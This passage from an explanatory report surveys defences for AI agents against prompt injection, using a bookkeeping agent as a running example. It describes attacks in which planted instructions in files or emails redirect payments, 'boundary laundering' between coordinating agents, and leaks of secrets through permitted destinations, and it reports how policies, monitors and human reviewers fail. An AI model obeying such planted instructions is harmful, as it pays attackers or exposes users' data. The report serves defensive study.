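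*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts 144 combinations of an AgentDojo banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in the task's plan. In the other 47, the plan already contained everything the attacker needed. A fixed plan therefore stops about two thirds of these attacks, and only the policy can stop the rest.

Even the two thirds depend on a sensible plan. One task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that looped through the file and called whichever tool each line named. With the policy checks turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could use any of those tools.

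### What the separation costs

CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which cites the original work. Later reruns produced much lower figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks, and newly generated attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against it, compared with 17.5% with no defence. The reruns used different models and adapted CaMeL's software in different ways, which probably explains part of the gap.

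The policy checks explain another part. When Garby and colleagues turned them on, CaMeL blocked every attack on the banking tasks, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about half, to 37.5%. Many of the tasks had become impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, but a strict policy forbids that.

Planning without reading is also hard in itself, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a full description of what each tool returns before the agents performed reasonably well. On a set of industrial tasks, without any policy checks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. If this trend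 continues, the fixed plan will lower success rates less as models improve, though better planning would not help with tasks that the policy forbids.

### Refinements since 2025

Several groups have tried to make the checks less wasteful. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before the interpreter runs any of it. Their system turns the program into a map of every route it could take, and then tests the map against rules such as

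AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "on every route, at every point". The rule allows a plan to send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a route that breaks it, which the privileged model uses to write a better plan. The rule on sending money would be too strict for the bookkeeping agent, because the amounts come from suppliers' invoices. The deployer could apply it to recipients only, and separately require each amount to match an order.

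*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which takes the policy into account while planning. It completes more tasks and needs less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies but planned without regard to them. FIDES, a predecessor from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data by source. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES.

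Like Rajani and colleagues, Garby and colleagues let untrusted values through if the plan "endorses" them in advance. They have a computer-checked proof that untrusted text cannot otherwise affect trusted values, though it may affect whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

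Both failures are close to version (b). The user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, the plan treated the file's contents as trusted, and an attacker had replaced them with a false request. CaMeL's developers had considered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop. Tags can show that an account number came from a supplier's email, but not whether the supplier wrote the email.

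Another weakness appears when deployers divide a job among several AI agents. Suppose one agent reads the firm's mail, another makes payments, a coordinator instructs both, and all three run CaMeL. The coordinator's program inserts a summary of the mail into its message to the payment agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model reads the summary, including any order the attacker planted, as a trusted request.

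Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and demonstrate it with a planted instruction to send job applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something a tool returned. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it separately, and never with the two channels. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any defence.

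### Simpler designs

Deployers can sometimes use a simpler design than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an AI agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | On the bookkeeping agent |
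|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The manager's request starts a standard payment run, which ordinary software carries out |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | An email cannot add a call but can still change an amount or an account |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | One model per email answers only whether it is an invoice |
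| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text | The privileged model passes on an account number without seeing it |
| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program fetches, matches and pays the invoices |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the stream when the model no longer needs it | If the manager pastes in a supplier's message, it is gone before the model writes its reply |

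The map-reduce pattern shows how a design can limit what an attacker gains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an agent that searches files for invoices and emails them to an accounts department. A malicious file could trick the model reading it into answering "yes, this is an invoice". But the attacker could have achieved as much by submitting a false invoice, and so gains nothing from the injection.

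"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents probably can't be secured with current models. It recommends building agents for particular jobs and combining several design patterns. This approach suits bookkeeping, because the work is much the same every week. An assistant meant to handle any request would lose more of its usefulness under the restrictions these patterns impose.

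### Checking each payment

The patterns assume that something outside the model can refuse a tool call. By default, the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined do not check whom a call is for or whether its amount and recipient are allowed. *Delegation Without Trust* reports a similar gap in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and only partial protection in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but their conclusion agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's independent one.

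Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, the recipient is approved, the amount is under a ceiling and, where needed, a trusted code guards against repeating the payment. It blocked all 48 of his prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned from each refusal. Even software this simple needs testing. An early version rejected amounts greater than the ceiling, so it let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", which is not greater than anything.

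*AGENTCAP* ties each permission to a single request. In its banking example, an agent that wants to send money must first declare a purpose from a fixed list. If the request meets the policy, the system issues a signed permission that expires after 30 seconds and works for one payment. The system refuses the request if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted text. An account that also appears in the user's request or in trusted records is acceptable, so the firm's regular suppliers would still be paid.

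On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, much less than in the reruns of CaMeL. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only made the model write something false, and others used details that the policy had not marked as sensitive. The researchers have not yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it, so GPT-5.4's rate may not stay at zero.

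### A leak that permissions cannot stop

Permissions work best when the harm depends on where something goes, such as money sent to the wrong account. They work less well when the destination is legitimate but the content is harmful. For example, the bookkeeping agent may need to email suppliers about their invoices, and a planted instruction could make it include a competing supplier's prices.

*DelegateGuard* contains a short proof that permissions alone cannot prevent this. Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow a message by looking at

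f(holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination, lineage),

where the labels describe the kind of data and the lineage records who passed the permission on. The message's text is not in the formula. If the monitor allows a harmless email to a supplier, it must therefore also allow a harmful one for which everything in the formula is the same. When outsiders can see what arrives at that destination, the secret is out.

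The proof applies when the secret has the same label as harmless data, or when the agent can leave the label off. A system that tracks the source of every value could distinguish some secrets from harmless data, for instance by labelling each supplier's prices differently. But it would still have to let some text through, and a model can reword a secret in many ways.

The experiments match the proof. A small model leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent was allowed to post public comments. In a related test, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak but also prevented 80% of legitimate tasks. *DelegateGuard* recommends combining permissions with some control over content.

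The permissions also have to be right. When the researchers added one external web address to the list of allowed destinations for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor correctly enforced a list that was too permissive.

### Why a person's approval can fail

Asking a person to approve a payment is the nearest equivalent of an employer's second signature, but this safeguard works only if the person checks the payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

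The best evidence comes from programming, where AI agents ask permission to run commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But in a test by Anthropic, summarised on the blog Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%.

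Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points to the same conclusion. Of 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, 105 involved a failure of human review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the agent was about to do.

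A second signature does not solve the problem if both people sign without checking. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of bad payments, two would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Real colleagues would probably do worse, because each tends to assume that the other has looked. The second person adds much more by doing a different check, such as phoning the supplier.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each action. In the same Anthropic figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, perhaps because they find plans more worth reading. The bookkeeping service could show the accounts manager one list of payments each Monday, with payments to any new account at the top. Ordinary software should produce the list from the payment orders and the supplier records, because a hijacked agent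 that wrote the list could describe the attacker's account as a supplier's.

### Keeping records

An employer also keeps records, both to find out what went wrong and to notice trouble early. David C advises deployers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's tool calls and everything it reads and writes. Attackers usually need several attempts, so the first sign of an attack may be a series of failed calls, which a deployer that records only completed payments would miss.

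AgentCap records each decision as it is made, and every permission contains a reference to its record. This avoids relying on a log pieced together afterwards, which may not match what happened.

AgentCap goes further and acts on the record, much as an employer might suspend a clerk. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. AgentCap multiplies the score by 0.7 whenever a request is refused or the deployer's software flags a completed call as abnormal, so three such events lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses the power to make changes after the second event and all its permissions after the third. This would contain a hijacked agent quickly, but a stranger might need only three planted emails to stop the firm paying anyone until a person restored the agent's access.

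### What public bodies expect

David C organised his advice around TS 104 223, a baseline security standard for AI from ETSI, the European standards body. The standard calls for giving an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which is also the main requirement of the confused-deputy view. It also covers human oversight and the logging of what systems and users do, which are closer to an employer's duties. It does not prescribe a design such as CaMeL. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it, but a court might consider it when deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care.

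Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. These must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. This requirement fits the instrument view well, since it concerns how easily someone else can take control of the system. The duty falls on the "provider" who puts the system on the market. In the bookkeeping example, the software company would be the provider and the firm would be the "deployer".

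A service that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applications is. Applicants have a motive to hide instructions in a CV. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses like this to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. It has asked for comments on threats including indirect prompt injection, and on how organisations should identify their agents and authorise what they do. NIST's standards are usually voluntary too, but a common way to record whose request an agent is carrying out would still help the bookkeeping firm's bank, which now sees only a valid payment order from its customer.
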